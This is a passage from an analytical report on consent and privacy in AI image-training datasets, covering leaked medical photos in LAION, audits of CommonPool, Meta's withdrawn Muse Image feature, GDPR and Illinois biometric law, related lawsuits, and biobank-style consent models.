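Lapine had signed a release that allowed the photographs for her medical care. The doctor later died, and she believes somebody stole the pictures from his files, though she does not know how they reached the web. Once they were online, they could be indexed and downloaded without anyone making a decision about her. An archive of the web recorded each picture's address, LAION's software copied the address into its index, and anyone who downloaded the dataset fetched the picture. In PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022), Lapine compares this to "receiving stolen property".

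However the scope of her consent is interpreted, it did not cover training an image generator. The wording of the release was not at fault, and a more careful form would not have protected her from a leak. Only someone who handled the data after the leak could have protected her, by checking what the scraper had collected.

When someone asked about removing the photographs, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting them was responsible, because the dataset's creators "are not hosting any of these images". Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, cite this as an example of creators leaving removal to the people affected. The reply is partly right, since only the website could take the photographs themselves offline.

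But LAION, unlike the website, controlled whether its index directed developers to a patient's face. It used this control after a researcher found links to child sexual abuse material, withdrawing the dataset in December 2023 and releasing a version without the known links in August 2024.

An article in The Decoder, *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample*, argues that the pictures would never have reached the dataset if they had not been online, where they should never have been. Putting them online was the first wrong, but it doesn't excuse the later ones. Software that collects every picture it can reach will also collect leaked ones, and its makers can predict this even if they can't predict which pictures those will be.

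LAION-5B also included children who were too young to consent. Fortune (2024) reported that Human Rights Watch had found at least 170 links in the dataset to photographs and personal details of Brazilian children, taken from personal blogs and social media. The organisation thought the real number was much higher.

### The contents of CommonPool

Lapine found her photographs by chance, so her case can't show how common such pictures are. Hong and colleagues studied the question more systematically in CommonPool, an index of 12.8 billion web pictures with captions. Its creators released it in April 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B and warned that it very probably contained sensitive data. Their download software blurs faces unless the user turns this off.

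In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, a thousandth of the whole. To test the blurring, they ran a second face detector, made by Amazon, on 100,000 of these. It reported faces in 1,445 pictures where the original detector had found none. The researchers checked each one and confirmed human faces in 854; the others were drawings or mistakes. At the same rate, the full index would contain about 109 million pictures with unblurred faces, and the researchers put the range at 100 to 119 million.

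That estimate is a minimum, because both detectors could have missed the same face. But most of the faces were very small, so it does not mean 100 million recognisable portraits. Blurring also protects people less than it seems to when the caption names them.

The researchers also searched for résumés by keyword, which led to 3,634 downloadable pictures. Of these, 805 showed a legible and apparently genuine résumé or cover letter. For 168 of the 805, the researchers found an online profile or news article that matched the document on at least three details, such as job title and university. From this they estimate that the full index has at least 136,000 résumés of people who can be traced online. Some of the documents gave home addresses, disabilities or criminal records, which job applicants have good reason to tell an employer but no reason to expect in a dataset.

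The sample also contained passports, credit cards and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Many of the pictures of children came from news articles and blogs. A parent may well have agreed to the article, giving the same kind of limited consent that Lapine gave her doctor.

By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample no longer worked. About a fifth of those failed because the website refused access, so some pictures that were once public had probably been restricted. People who downloaded CommonPool earlier may still have copies.

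### How a website's refusal gets lost

Website owners have more ways to refuse the use of pictures than the people in them do, but even the owners' refusals often fail. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* examines the same dataset and reviews the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supply the most pictures. These domains account for about 45% of the English-language entries in the paper's sample, and 60% of their pictures came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

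A dataset's users can easily miss such terms. CommonPool lists the address of each image file but not the address of the page where the image appeared. Many websites store their images with another company, such as Amazon, so a user who tries to check the terms may find Amazon's instead of the website's.

Site owners can also use a file called robots.txt to list the automated programs they want to keep out. The researchers looked at pictures from sites whose files mention GPTBot, the program OpenAI uses to collect web pages. In 93% of cases, the owner had banned it completely. But CommonPool's download software doesn't identify itself by that name, or by any other that owners usually ban, so it can collect pictures from sites whose owners have tried to keep AI developers out.

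Refusals can also come too late. CommonPool's addresses come from Common Crawl, a public web archive whose crawler follows robots.txt. Of the pictures from sites whose robots.txt mentions this crawler, 89% now come from sites that ban it completely. The researchers suspect that many owners added the ban after Common Crawl had archived their pages. CommonPool still directs its users to those sites.

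These figures concern websites, and a website's refusal is a poor substitute for a person's. A company may ban scraping to protect its business or reduce the load on its servers, and a site that allows scraping has no authority to consent to the use of its visitors' faces. The study also covers only the largest domains and English captions. It does show that the process loses refusals written in a standard machine-readable format, and the wedding guest has no such format for refusing.

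### Ultrasound pictures and their intended audience

Pregnancy ultrasounds are medical images, like Lapine's photographs, but many people choose to share them, as they do Flickr albums. Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Image Datasets*, searched for them in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. They trained a classifier to recognise ultrasounds and ran it on all 400 million entries. After removing duplicates and checking the results by eye, they had 833 pictures. Text-recognition software found names, places, dates or phone numbers in 191 of them, and all four in 18.

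These counts are rough. When the researchers checked 200 pictures by hand, they found that only 62% of the names the software reported were correct and that it had missed about two-thirds of the real ones. Some pictures also don't expose a patient. The 833 include stock photographs and advertisements for ultrasound machines, and some of the 67 baby shower invitations may be shop templates with invented names. But a real invitation can give a family's name and address, and the date of the party.

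Lohanimit and colleagues use Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to explain what is wrong with collecting such pictures. On this theory, sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which people first disclosed it. Parents who post an ultrasound expect friends and relatives to congratulate them, and using the picture to train an image generator breaks the norms of that setting. The researchers cite a survey of 117 pregnant women on Facebook, most of whom shared their ultrasounds with friends and family.

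The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because pictures that stayed within a closed group would not normally reach a web archive. The parents whose pictures are in LAION-400M may have been more willing to post publicly, or a relative may have reposted the picture for them. Still, people can intend a picture for friends even when they post it where strangers can see it, just as they can talk on a bus without addressing the other passengers.

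Lohanimit and colleagues recommend informed consent for dataset pictures, but they built their own classifier from ultrasound pictures scraped from the web. Their set was small and they collected it to expose a privacy problem, but the parents whose pictures it included were in much the same position as those in LAION-400M.

### Consent by default on Instagram

Companies can also claim consent from a setting that people never touched. In July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator that let users mention any public Instagram account in a request and make new images from that account's pictures. Meta had opted in all public accounts automatically, as Dent reported in *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures* (2026). Meta did not notify account owners when somebody used their accounts this way, according to The News International's *Your public Instagram photos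 are now AI fodder by default* (2026).

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the talent agency CAA and several actors objected, and Meta withdrew the feature after three days (Stan, 2026, *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*). Meta said it had wanted to let people control whether others could use their public pictures in this way. In a statement printed in AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026), it conceded that the feature had "missed the mark" and said it was no longer available.

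Leaving a default unchanged can be good evidence of consent when people know about the setting, can change it easily and leave it alone for a long time. Three days was too short for most Instagram users to show consent this way, and many may never have heard of the setting. Allegra Spender, an Australian member of parliament, opted out at once, but she already knew about the tool. The friends and children who appear on other people's accounts had no setting to change.

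The feature that Meta withdrew generated pictures, although Kotzer (2026), in *Meta Removes Latest AI Integration On Instagram Following SAG-AFTRA Backlash*, describes the posts as "training material". A generator uses an existing picture to produce a new image, usually of the same person. The new image can embarrass or deceive, and the person can point to it and complain. Switching off the feature ends this use of the picture.

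Training uses a picture together with millions of others to adjust the model's internal settings. The model's images usually show somebody else, so the person in the picture may never notice, but Hong and colleagues mention that researchers have got Stable Diffusion to produce near-copies of some training pictures. Training is also much harder to undo. Somebody might accept training but refuse to let strangers generate pictures of them, or the reverse, so permission for one does not include the other. Withdrawing the Instagram feature did not settle whether Meta may train on the same pictures.

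### Whether posting in public permits reuse

The argument for all these practices is that people who post publicly accept that others will reuse what they post, since they could have chosen a private account. On this view, everyone knows that strangers can save a picture and that search engines copy millions of them, and the web would hardly function if every copy needed individual permission. The argument concludes that if posting implies consent to being copied by a search engine, it also implies consent to being copied into a dataset.

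The argument works for some uses. A person who puts a portrait on a public page can't reasonably complain that strangers looked at it or linked to it. The comparison with search engines is weaker, because a search engine normally directs people to the page where the owner put the picture, and drops the picture from its results some time after the owner deletes it. FFHQ still distributes pictures that their owners have removed from Flickr.

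The age of the pictures also weakens the argument. The Flickr pictures in YFCC100M date from 2014 or earlier, and CommonPool draws on copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022. Few people posting a party photograph in 2008 could have expected anyone to measure the guests' faces or train a program to draw new ones, though they might have expected a stranger to come across the picture. Privacy scholars use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people have when information about them is public but scattered and hard to find. Hong and colleagues point out that scraping removes this protection by gathering the information in one place.

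The argument also depends on the person pictured having posted the photograph. Lapine did not post hers, and neither did the Brazilian children or most wedding guests. A scraper cannot distinguish these photographs from a selfie that somebody posted for anyone to use, so a dataset creator who relies on implied consent may be including people who did nothing to imply it.

Expecting a use of a photograph is different from permitting it. People who post pictures in 2026 are more likely to know that companies train AI models on them, so the argument that they expected this use will gradually get stronger. But someone who knows about scraping and posts anyway may only have decided that staying in touch with friends is worth the risk. If expectation were enough, a company could widen the scope of everyone's consent by scraping so openly that it no longer surprised anyone. A setting that allows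 training, off until the person in the picture turns it on, would be far better evidence of consent.

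## European and Illinois law on using a face for a new purpose

European law often lets a company use someone's picture without consent, while Illinois law generally requires written consent before a company scans a face. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data, and a separate rule restricts using the data for new purposes, whichever basis applies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers a much narrower range of data, mainly fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eyes, hands or face.

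Suppose a company photographs volunteers to test whether its face software makes more errors for some groups than for others. The form they sign gives the purpose as fairness testing. Two years later, the company uses the pictures to train a product that helps shops identify people on camera.

### When a photograph counts as biometric data

A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data under the GDPR, so the regulation applies to it. Article 4(14) defines "biometric data" more narrowly, as the results of "specific technical processing" that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Recital 51, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, adds that photographs meet this definition only when someone processes them by technical means that make such identification possible. Some papers on image datasets are therefore wrong to treat every picture of a face as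 biometric data. The definition covers a face template, which is the list of numbers that recognition software computes from a portrait to match it with others, but not a folder of portraits.

Article 9 prohibits the use of biometric data to identify a person uniquely, unless an exception applies. It also protects data on health and ethnic origin, among other things. If the company labels each face with an ethnic group for its fairness test, the volunteers' pictures could fall under Article 9 before anyone computes a template.

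### Purpose limitation and the compatibility test

Under Article 5(1)(b), controllers, the people or bodies that decide why and how to use personal data, must collect them for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". They may not process the data further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. This rule, called purpose limitation, does not ban every new use. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, a controller must consider five factors from Article 6(4), and may add others:

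- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context of the collection, especially the relationship between the person and the controller
- the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or replacing names with codes

Recital 50 includes the person's reasonable expectations in the context. Several of these factors would also be evidence of what someone consented to on Dougherty's account, but two purposes can be compatible even if the person never permitted the second. If the controller collected the data directly from people, it must at least tell them about the new purpose before using the data for it, under Article 13(3).

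Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, explains that a use that passes the test still needs a legal basis, because the test does not provide one. Recital 50 suggests that a compatible use can rely on the legal basis for the original collection. That works poorly when the basis was consent, because consent covers only the purposes a person agreed to.

Article 6(4) exempts a new use from the test when the person consents to that use, so if the volunteers agree to the shop product, the company doesn't need to compare it with fairness testing. The article doesn't address cases where only the original collection was based on consent. On a strict reading, the controller can't use the test in those cases, because it could otherwise get consent for one purpose and stretch it to cover similar ones. On a looser reading, which fits the wording better, the controller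 may apply the test but must find another legal basis for the new use. On either reading, the company can't rely on the volunteers' consent to fairness testing as its legal basis for the shop product.

### Specific and explicit consent

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Leaving a default setting unchanged, such as Instagram's setting for Muse Image, does not meet this definition. Article 7 requires controllers to be able to prove that a person consented. If the request for consent appears in a longer document, they must keep it distinct from the rest and word it plainly. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful.

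For data that Article 9 protects, consent must also be explicit and given for specified purposes. A student might conceivably have consented by walking past a poster at Duke, but not explicitly. A volunteer who signs a form that describes identification training has explicitly consented to it.

### Legitimate interests and AI training

A company that trains a model on millions of pictures can rarely ask everyone in them. Its usual alternative is Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that is necessary for someone's legitimate interests unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted its final guidance on this basis on 10 November 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) set three conditions, which a controller should assess and document before it starts:

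1. The interest is lawful, clearly articulated and real at the time.
2. The controller could not reasonably achieve it just as effectively in a less intrusive way.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not take precedence over it.

The shop product might have trouble meeting the second condition, because the company could recruit volunteers who agree to identification training. Under the third condition, the controller must consider what people reasonably expect. A company that uses this basis claims that its reasons are good enough without people's permission, and people have a right to object under Article 21.

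The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), issued for consultation, applies the same conditions to scraping. It covers private organisations that scrape the web themselves or hire someone to do it. Among other precautions, the board suggests considering synthetic data first and excluding websites that clearly oppose scraping. It accepts that a controller may not have to inform people individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The wedding guest whose picture Jordan uploaded might then never learn of the scraping and so never use the right to object.

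The European Commission wants the GDPR to mention AI training explicitly. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, includes an article that would let developers rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor saw no need for the article in a joint opinion of February 2026, according to the presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Member states also opposed it in April, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. However, they included a version of the article, Article 88bis, in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October.

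The campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" and argues in *AI* that companies' interests would automatically override people's rights. Cornelißen (2026) argues in *Daten-Omnibus* that the balancing test would remain, because the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which includes that test. Cornelißen's reading is more convincing, although a company would surely cite the new article as a sign that lawmakers wanted the balance to favour training.

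Neither version helps much with face templates, since a legitimate interest is not an exception to Article 9. The Council would add a narrow exception for sensitive data that end up in training material incidentally. A developer who found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A company that trains an identification product computes templates on purpose, so they would not be incidental. Neither version is law yet. Cornelißen reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions come after that.

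### The research exception

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR treats further processing for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, provided the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89. These include using no more data than necessary and, where the research allows it, using data that no longer identify anyone. A factsheet from the EDPB (2026) confirms that this presumption holds even if the original purpose had nothing to do with research. The controller does not have to carry out the compatibility test but still needs a legal basis. In a summary of its draft research guidelines, the EDPB says that the legal basis for the original processing must also suit the research.

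Recital 33 lets people consent to "certain areas of scientific research" if the work follows recognised ethical standards, because researchers often can't identify every purpose when they collect data. A volunteer could therefore consent to research on bias in face recognition without seeing a list of studies. People should also be able to consent to only some areas of research or parts of a project. The recital doesn't cover product development that isn't research.

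In its draft guidelines of April 2026, the EDPB (2026) also allows this kind of broad consent for sensitive data, if the consent is explicit. Researchers may instead be able to rely on a national or EU law that permits the work, or on the exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. That exception might cover a selfie on an open social media account, but it wouldn't cover a wedding guest's face in Jordan's album, because the guest didn't publish it.

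Much depends on what counts as research. Recital 159 recommends a broad reading that includes technological development and privately funded work, but no article defines the term. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed a definition that would cover "technological development and demonstration" and allow a commercial aim. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes how the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the file then proposed opposing versions. Aura Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's covers only autonomous work in the public interest. Some other members want the definition to state that training AI can be research, while others want it to state that it can't.

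Under the Commission's wording, the company could describe its shop product as technological development and claim that the new purpose was compatible. It would still have to show that the work aimed to contribute to "society's general knowledge and wellbeing" and met the field's ethical standards. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* of 27 November 2026 proposes defining research by its nature and methods instead of its expected contribution to innovation. That would be a better test for face datasets, because a company could not classify product training as research just by predicting that it would be useful.

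### Erasure

Under Article 17, people can have their data erased if they withdraw consent and the controller has no other legal basis, or if the processing was unlawful. A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request. If this rule had applied to DukeMTMC and a student had successfully requested erasure, the university would have had to do more than take down its website. The right has an exception for research that erasure would seriously impair, so the creator of a small, carefully balanced fairness dataset might be able to refuse.

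Article 17 applies to personal data and doesn't mention trained models. If someone can extract a recognisable picture of a person from a model, there is a good argument that the model still contains that person's data. The argument is less clear for an identification model if training on the picture only adjusted the model's settings.

### What the Illinois Act requires

The Illinois Act excludes photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers but includes a "scan of hand or face geometry". Before a private company or organisation obtains such a scan, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what specific purpose, and how long it will collect, store and use the scan. It must also get a written release. A company can't avoid these duties by arguing that its interests outweigh the person's, and the Act has no general exception for research on faces. State and local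 government agencies are exempt, as are contractors when working for them.

Companies must also publish a policy for destroying biometric data once they have achieved the initial purpose of collecting it, or within three years of their last interaction with the person if that comes sooner. They need consent to pass the data on, except to complete a transaction the person requested or to comply with the law. They may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, even if the person consents.

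People can sue without waiting for a regulator. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher, plus legal costs. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court counted every scan as a separate violation, so a company that repeatedly scanned the same few people could have owed very large sums. Lawmakers amended the Act in August 2024 so that a person can recover at most once when a company repeatedly collects the same data from them by the same method.

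The limit for disclosure is similar but applies separately to each recipient. If a dataset creator sent one person's face template to 50 laboratories without consent, the amended wording would seem to allow 50 recoveries.

### How the suits over Diversity in Faces ended

In 2020, Illinois residents sued IBM under the Act over Diversity in Faces, a collection of Flickr portraits with facial measurements that included their pictures. They also sued several companies that had obtained the collection. A judge let most of the claims against IBM proceed, including the claim that it had collected biometric data without consent (Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*). Both sides later agreed to end the case, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*, so the court made no final ruling on whether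 IBM needed releases from the people pictured.

In October 2022, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled for Microsoft in *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022). Steven Vance had uploaded nearly 19,000 public pictures to Flickr, and at least 61 were in the dataset. Tim Janecyk, the other plaintiff, had taken 24 of the dataset's pictures, many showing strangers on the streets of Chicago. Two people working for Microsoft had downloaded the dataset in February 2019. A contractor in Washington state was deciding how to test a face recognition product that Microsoft was considering buying, and an intern in New York was studying how people judge whether faces look alike. Both found the pictures unsuitable, and neither was interested in the facial measurements.

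Judge James Robart ruled that the Act doesn't apply outside Illinois, and that the relevant events had not happened "primarily and substantially" there. The plaintiffs lived in Illinois and had uploaded their pictures there, but other companies had collected the pictures and measured the faces. Microsoft might have stored encrypted pieces of the dataset in a Chicago data centre, but the judge considered that too slight a connection to Illinois. He agreed that the rule on written releases covers obtaining data, not storing them in encrypted form afterwards. He also rejected a claim that Microsoft had unjustly profited, for lack of evidence that it had gained anything.

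The ruling therefore doesn't establish that anyone consented, or that reusing Flickr portraits is lawful. It also shows a weakness in IBM's controls. The dataset's terms allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited identifying the people pictured, but the contractor filled in IBM's questionnaire and got access for a project that is hard to describe as non-commercial.

Amazon won on similar grounds. A judge dismissed the case against Google in March 2024, but the plaintiffs amended their complaint, and Google got only part of the amended version dismissed. The two sides later settled on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. Inside Privacy's account, which counts Google among the winners, is therefore out of date.

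### Everalbum's photographs and models

Paying people does not remove their pictures' influence from a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive consumers, used a different remedy against Everalbum. The company ran Ever, an app where people stored family photographs and videos for safekeeping. According to the FTC's allegations, as summarised by Millar and Marshall, between September 2017 and August 2019 Everalbum combined users' pictures with millions from public sources to develop face recognition for a security product, which it sold to businesses.

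The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had switched on face recognition for most users with no way to turn it off. The exceptions were users in three US states and the European Union, presumably because of the laws there. The company had promised to delete users' pictures when they closed their accounts, but kept the pictures indefinitely.

The settlement required Everalbum to delete those pictures, the face data it had derived from users who had not consented, and any face recognition models it had developed from users' pictures without their express consent. JOLT Digest reports that Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the deletion of models an "important course correction" after earlier settlements. A separate lawsuit under the Illinois Act, over the same users' photographs, settled that February, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*.

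This remedy comes much closer to undoing the unauthorised use than a payment would. But the FTC's case depended largely on what Everalbum had told its users. The people in the millions of public pictures had no account and received no promises, and the deletion terms did not cover their photographs.

### The fairness volunteers and the shop product

Under the GDPR, the company from the start of this section would almost certainly need to ask its volunteers for new consent, because their consent to fairness testing isn't specific consent to identification training. The compatibility test, if the company can use it at all, also weighs against the company. The two purposes share little beyond the use of faces, the volunteers were trying to help reduce errors, and the product could be used to recognise them in a shop. The company could reply that training on varied faces makes identification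 fairer. That is a real benefit, but measuring a system's errors is still a different activity from building a system to sell.

The company also needs an exception under Article 9, because it will compute face templates. Getting explicit consent to the new purpose is safer than arguing that Article 9 does not apply. The company might argue that the article covers biometric data used "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, whereas training only teaches the software to distinguish faces in general and nobody is trying to identify the volunteers. This argument has some merit, but relying on it would be a considerable risk, because software learns to identify people by sorting pictures according to who is in them.

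In Illinois, the answer depends first on whether the fairness test scanned face geometry. If the company only counted how often its software failed to find a face, it may never have made a template, and the Act may not have applied. Training the identification product would then produce the first scans, and the company would need a new notice and release for each volunteer. With 1,000 volunteers and no releases, it could owe $1 million for negligence or $5 million for recklessness.

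If the company had already made templates under a valid release for fairness testing, it could argue that reusing them is not a new collection. The Act is less clear here than the GDPR, because it has no separate rule on changes of purpose. But the original notice had to state what the company would use the templates for. The company should also have destroyed them once the fairness test was over, so it would struggle to explain why it still had them two years later.

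Changing the facts changes how much each law protects the volunteers:

| Change to the facts | GDPR | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| Another company obtains the pictures and trains the product | It needs its own legal basis and an Article 9 exception | It needs its own releases before scanning the faces |
| All the scanning and training happens in New York | The regulation can still apply if the company is established in the EU | The Act probably doesn't apply, even to volunteers who live in Illinois |
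| A university trains the model for a study | The purpose is presumed compatible, but the templates still need an Article 9 exception | A private university generally needs releases; a state agency is exempt |
| A volunteer has a change of mind after training | The volunteer can withdraw consent and usually have the pictures erased; the model is a harder case | The Act gives no right to withdraw, only the duty to destroy data on schedule |

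New consent from every volunteer would cover only the training. The finished product scans the faces of shoppers, who have not consented, so a shop in Chicago would need a written release from each of them, and a shop in Paris would need its own exception under Article 9.

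## Broad, tiered, dynamic and collective consent

The company in the previous section would have to ask its volunteers again, because their consent form covered only fairness testing. Biobanks have had the same problem for decades. Donors give tissue and health data long before anyone has planned most of the studies that will use them, and a large biobank can't easily contact half a million people before each study. Most of the consent models that researchers now propose for pictures of people come from biobanks.

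Suppose a laboratory photographs 1,000 volunteers to test face detection. Three years later, another laboratory wants the pictures to train software that estimates people's ages. What happens next depends on the consent model:

| Model | What the volunteers are asked at the start | What happens to the new request | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | May we use your pictures to test face detection? | The first laboratory contacts every volunteer again | Each volunteer |
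| Broad | May researchers use your pictures for face research, within these limits? | A committee checks whether age estimation is within the limits | The committee, applying limits the volunteers accepted |
| Tiered | Which of these kinds of use do you allow? | The laboratory releases the pictures of those who ticked a matching box | Each volunteer, in advance |
| Dynamic | May we tell you about new uses through this website? | The website describes the request, and volunteers respond | Each volunteer, who can later change the answer |
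| Board or trust | Will you let a group of participants decide for everyone? | The second laboratory applies to the group | The group |

Specific consent gives volunteers the most control, but repeating it takes a lot of work. The laboratory would have to find 1,000 people after three years and leave out anyone who had moved, died or ignored the letter. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* (Wiertz and Boldt, 2022) also describes consent fatigue, in which people who receive many similar requests stop reading them and agree out of habit. Neither problem is serious for a small dataset with one or two new uses, so specific consent works well there.

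### Broad consent under the US Common Rule

Broad consent covers future studies that nobody has described yet, but it has limits. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* distinguishes it from blanket consent, which has no limits. Broad consent typically excludes some kinds of research, such as commercial work, and its safeguards typically include an ethics committee and a right to withdraw.

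The Common Rule, the US regulation for federally supported research on people, has included broad consent since January 2019. *Understanding Broad Consent* (Maloy and Bass, 2020) explains that researchers previously had to get consent for each study or ask a review board to waive the requirement. Broad consent applies only to storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable private information or identifiable biological samples. People agree once, and a review board then usually checks whether each new use is within their consent, according to *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*.

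Portraits that volunteers gave to a university would probably count as identifiable private information, but pictures from public websites probably would not. Andrews and colleagues point out that researchers already avoid ethics review of such pictures because the rules class public data as minimal risk. The provision is therefore most useful to dataset creators who already planned to ask people for consent. A company that pays for its own dataset generally doesn't have to follow the Common Rule.

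### Whether agreeing to unspecified uses is consent

Critics of broad consent argue that a biobank can't inform people about risks it doesn't know. Caulfield and Murdoch (2017), in *Genes, cells, and biobanks*, cite this objection and a review of Canadian law which concluded that broad consent did not seem to meet the legal and ethical requirements for information. They add that the Common Rule's endorsement did not settle the dispute, since a regulator can permit a practice without showing that it is real consent.

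Manson replies that donors can permit research in general without knowing the individual studies. In *The Biobank Consent Debate against meta consent*, Manson adds the condition that somebody partly independent must monitor the research.

Another reply is that donors consent to a system of oversight more than to research. Boers, van Delden and Bredenoord (2015) titled an editorial on this view *Broad Consent Is Consent for Governance*. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* explains that, on this view, donors hand control to a governing group they trust. They need to think about whether to trust that group, which should include participants.

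Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, add that the critics' position would be hard on people who want to give broad consent. If broad consent can never be informed, researchers would have to refuse it even from a donor who has thought about it and wants to support medical research in general. They also suspect that some critics object only to the breadth of the consent.

The defenders have the better argument, but it applies to fewer datasets than it may seem to, because the oversight people consent to has to exist. A laboratory that puts volunteers' faces on a public website has no committee to examine the age-estimation request, so it can't defend its form as consent to governance. A US review board could decide that age estimation counts as face research, but, as in the Duke case, it is not supposed to consider what shops or border guards might do with the software.

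Broad consent can last up to 30 years in Europe, and laws and research practices can change completely in that time. Wiertz and Boldt mention that some participants will have forgotten they agreed, so their not withdrawing is weak evidence of what they want. They suggest regularly publishing information about current studies, which would help people who remember to look for it.

### Tiered consent and the Houston trial

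Tiered consent lets people choose which uses to permit from a list. A form for photographs of faces might have separate boxes for face detection, identification, image generation and commercial use. The best evidence that these choices matter comes from genome research.

McGuire and colleagues (2011), in *To share or not to share*, ran a randomised trial with 323 adults who were joining one of six genome studies at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. Each person received one of three forms. D’Abramo, Schildmann and Vollmann (2015), in *Research participants’ perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, describe the differences:

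- The traditional form, given to 110 people, asked them to accept public release of their genetic data and offered no alternative.
- The binary form, given to 103, let them choose between public release and no release.
- The tiered form, given to 110, added a third choice, release only through a database with controlled access.

At first, 83.9% of all participants agreed to public release. At a follow-up visit, the researchers explained all three forms and let everyone choose again. Public release fell to 53.1%, while 33.1% chose controlled access and 13.7% chose no sharing. Only one person left a genome study because of concerns about sharing.

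People who received the traditional form could refuse public release only by refusing the study, and the first figure includes all of them. The drop therefore does not mean that 30% of people changed their minds after learning more. The follow-up visit also gave people both more information and more options, so the totals can't separate the two effects. But almost half of the participants ended up with something narrower than public release, and most of them would have looked like willing public donors if the researchers had stopped at the first form.

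The results of a much larger experiment seem to conflict with this. In *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research*, Sanderson, Brothers and colleagues (2017) randomly gave patients of 11 US healthcare systems one of three descriptions of an imaginary biobank, which had either tiered consent and controlled data sharing, broad consent and controlled sharing, or broad consent and open sharing. About 66% said they would take part, and the description made no difference.

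The two results are compatible. In the survey by Sanderson and colleagues, each respondent saw one description, whereas the Houston participants eventually saw every option side by side. People may accept whichever reasonable form they are given and still prefer a narrower one when they know it exists. A high sign-up rate therefore doesn't prove that volunteers wanted their pictures to be public. The survey also has weaknesses. Agreeing to join an imaginary biobank committed respondents to nothing. Only 13,000 of the 82,328 people eligible (15.8%) completed the survey, and those who didn't may be less keen on research.

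Some people choose open sharing when they have an alternative. A cancer biobank in Texas required controlled sharing and offered open sharing as an extra. *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* reports that 122 of the 194 participants offered open sharing (63%) accepted. Researchers then explained the risks to 37 of those who had accepted, tested their understanding and asked them again. *An open access pilot freely sharing cancer genomic data* reports that most understood the risks adequately and still chose open sharing. Because all 37 had already accepted once, they can't represent cancer patients in general.

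A consent form for photographs should probably have a separate box for commercial use. Caulfield and Murdoch cite a 2016 study in which 68% of people were willing to give a biobank blanket consent, but only 55% if companies might profit from their samples.

The main difficulty with tiered consent comes after signing, when the dataset's creator has to record each person's choices and make sure that later users follow them. Wiertz and Boldt warn that nobody can guarantee this without a clear process. A face dataset would need a label on every picture, and anyone who made a derivative would have to copy the labels. The form may also leave out a use. If it lists identification and detection but not age estimation, the laboratory must again guess what people meant to allow.

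### What participants remember and understand

More choices help only if people understand them. D'Abramo and colleagues reviewed ten studies of people who had gone through a biobank consent process, and several gave discouraging results. In one American study of 229 participants, more than a quarter did not remember signing a consent form, and 54% could not correctly identify who they had agreed to share their genetic data with. They still felt they had understood enough to decide.

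People can forget a form they understood when they signed it, so these figures don't prove that the consent was invalid. The 54% is still worrying, because even Millum and Bromwich's undemanding standard requires people to know what they are permitting, including who may receive the data.

A Swedish study of 930 participants found that only 31.6% believed they could withdraw. If volunteers for a face dataset are similar, about two-thirds would never use their right to withdraw, however easy the procedure was. The dataset's creator could reduce this problem cheaply by reminding them of the right about once a year.

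Better explanations seem to help. In an Italian study, 430 cancer patients received information from several sources, and more than 95% of their answers in the final assessment were correct. By contrast, Kasperbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) write in *Incorporating Biobank Consent into a Healthcare Setting* that participants typically answer fewer than 80% of questions correctly on tests about biobanks, despite many attempts to simplify the forms.

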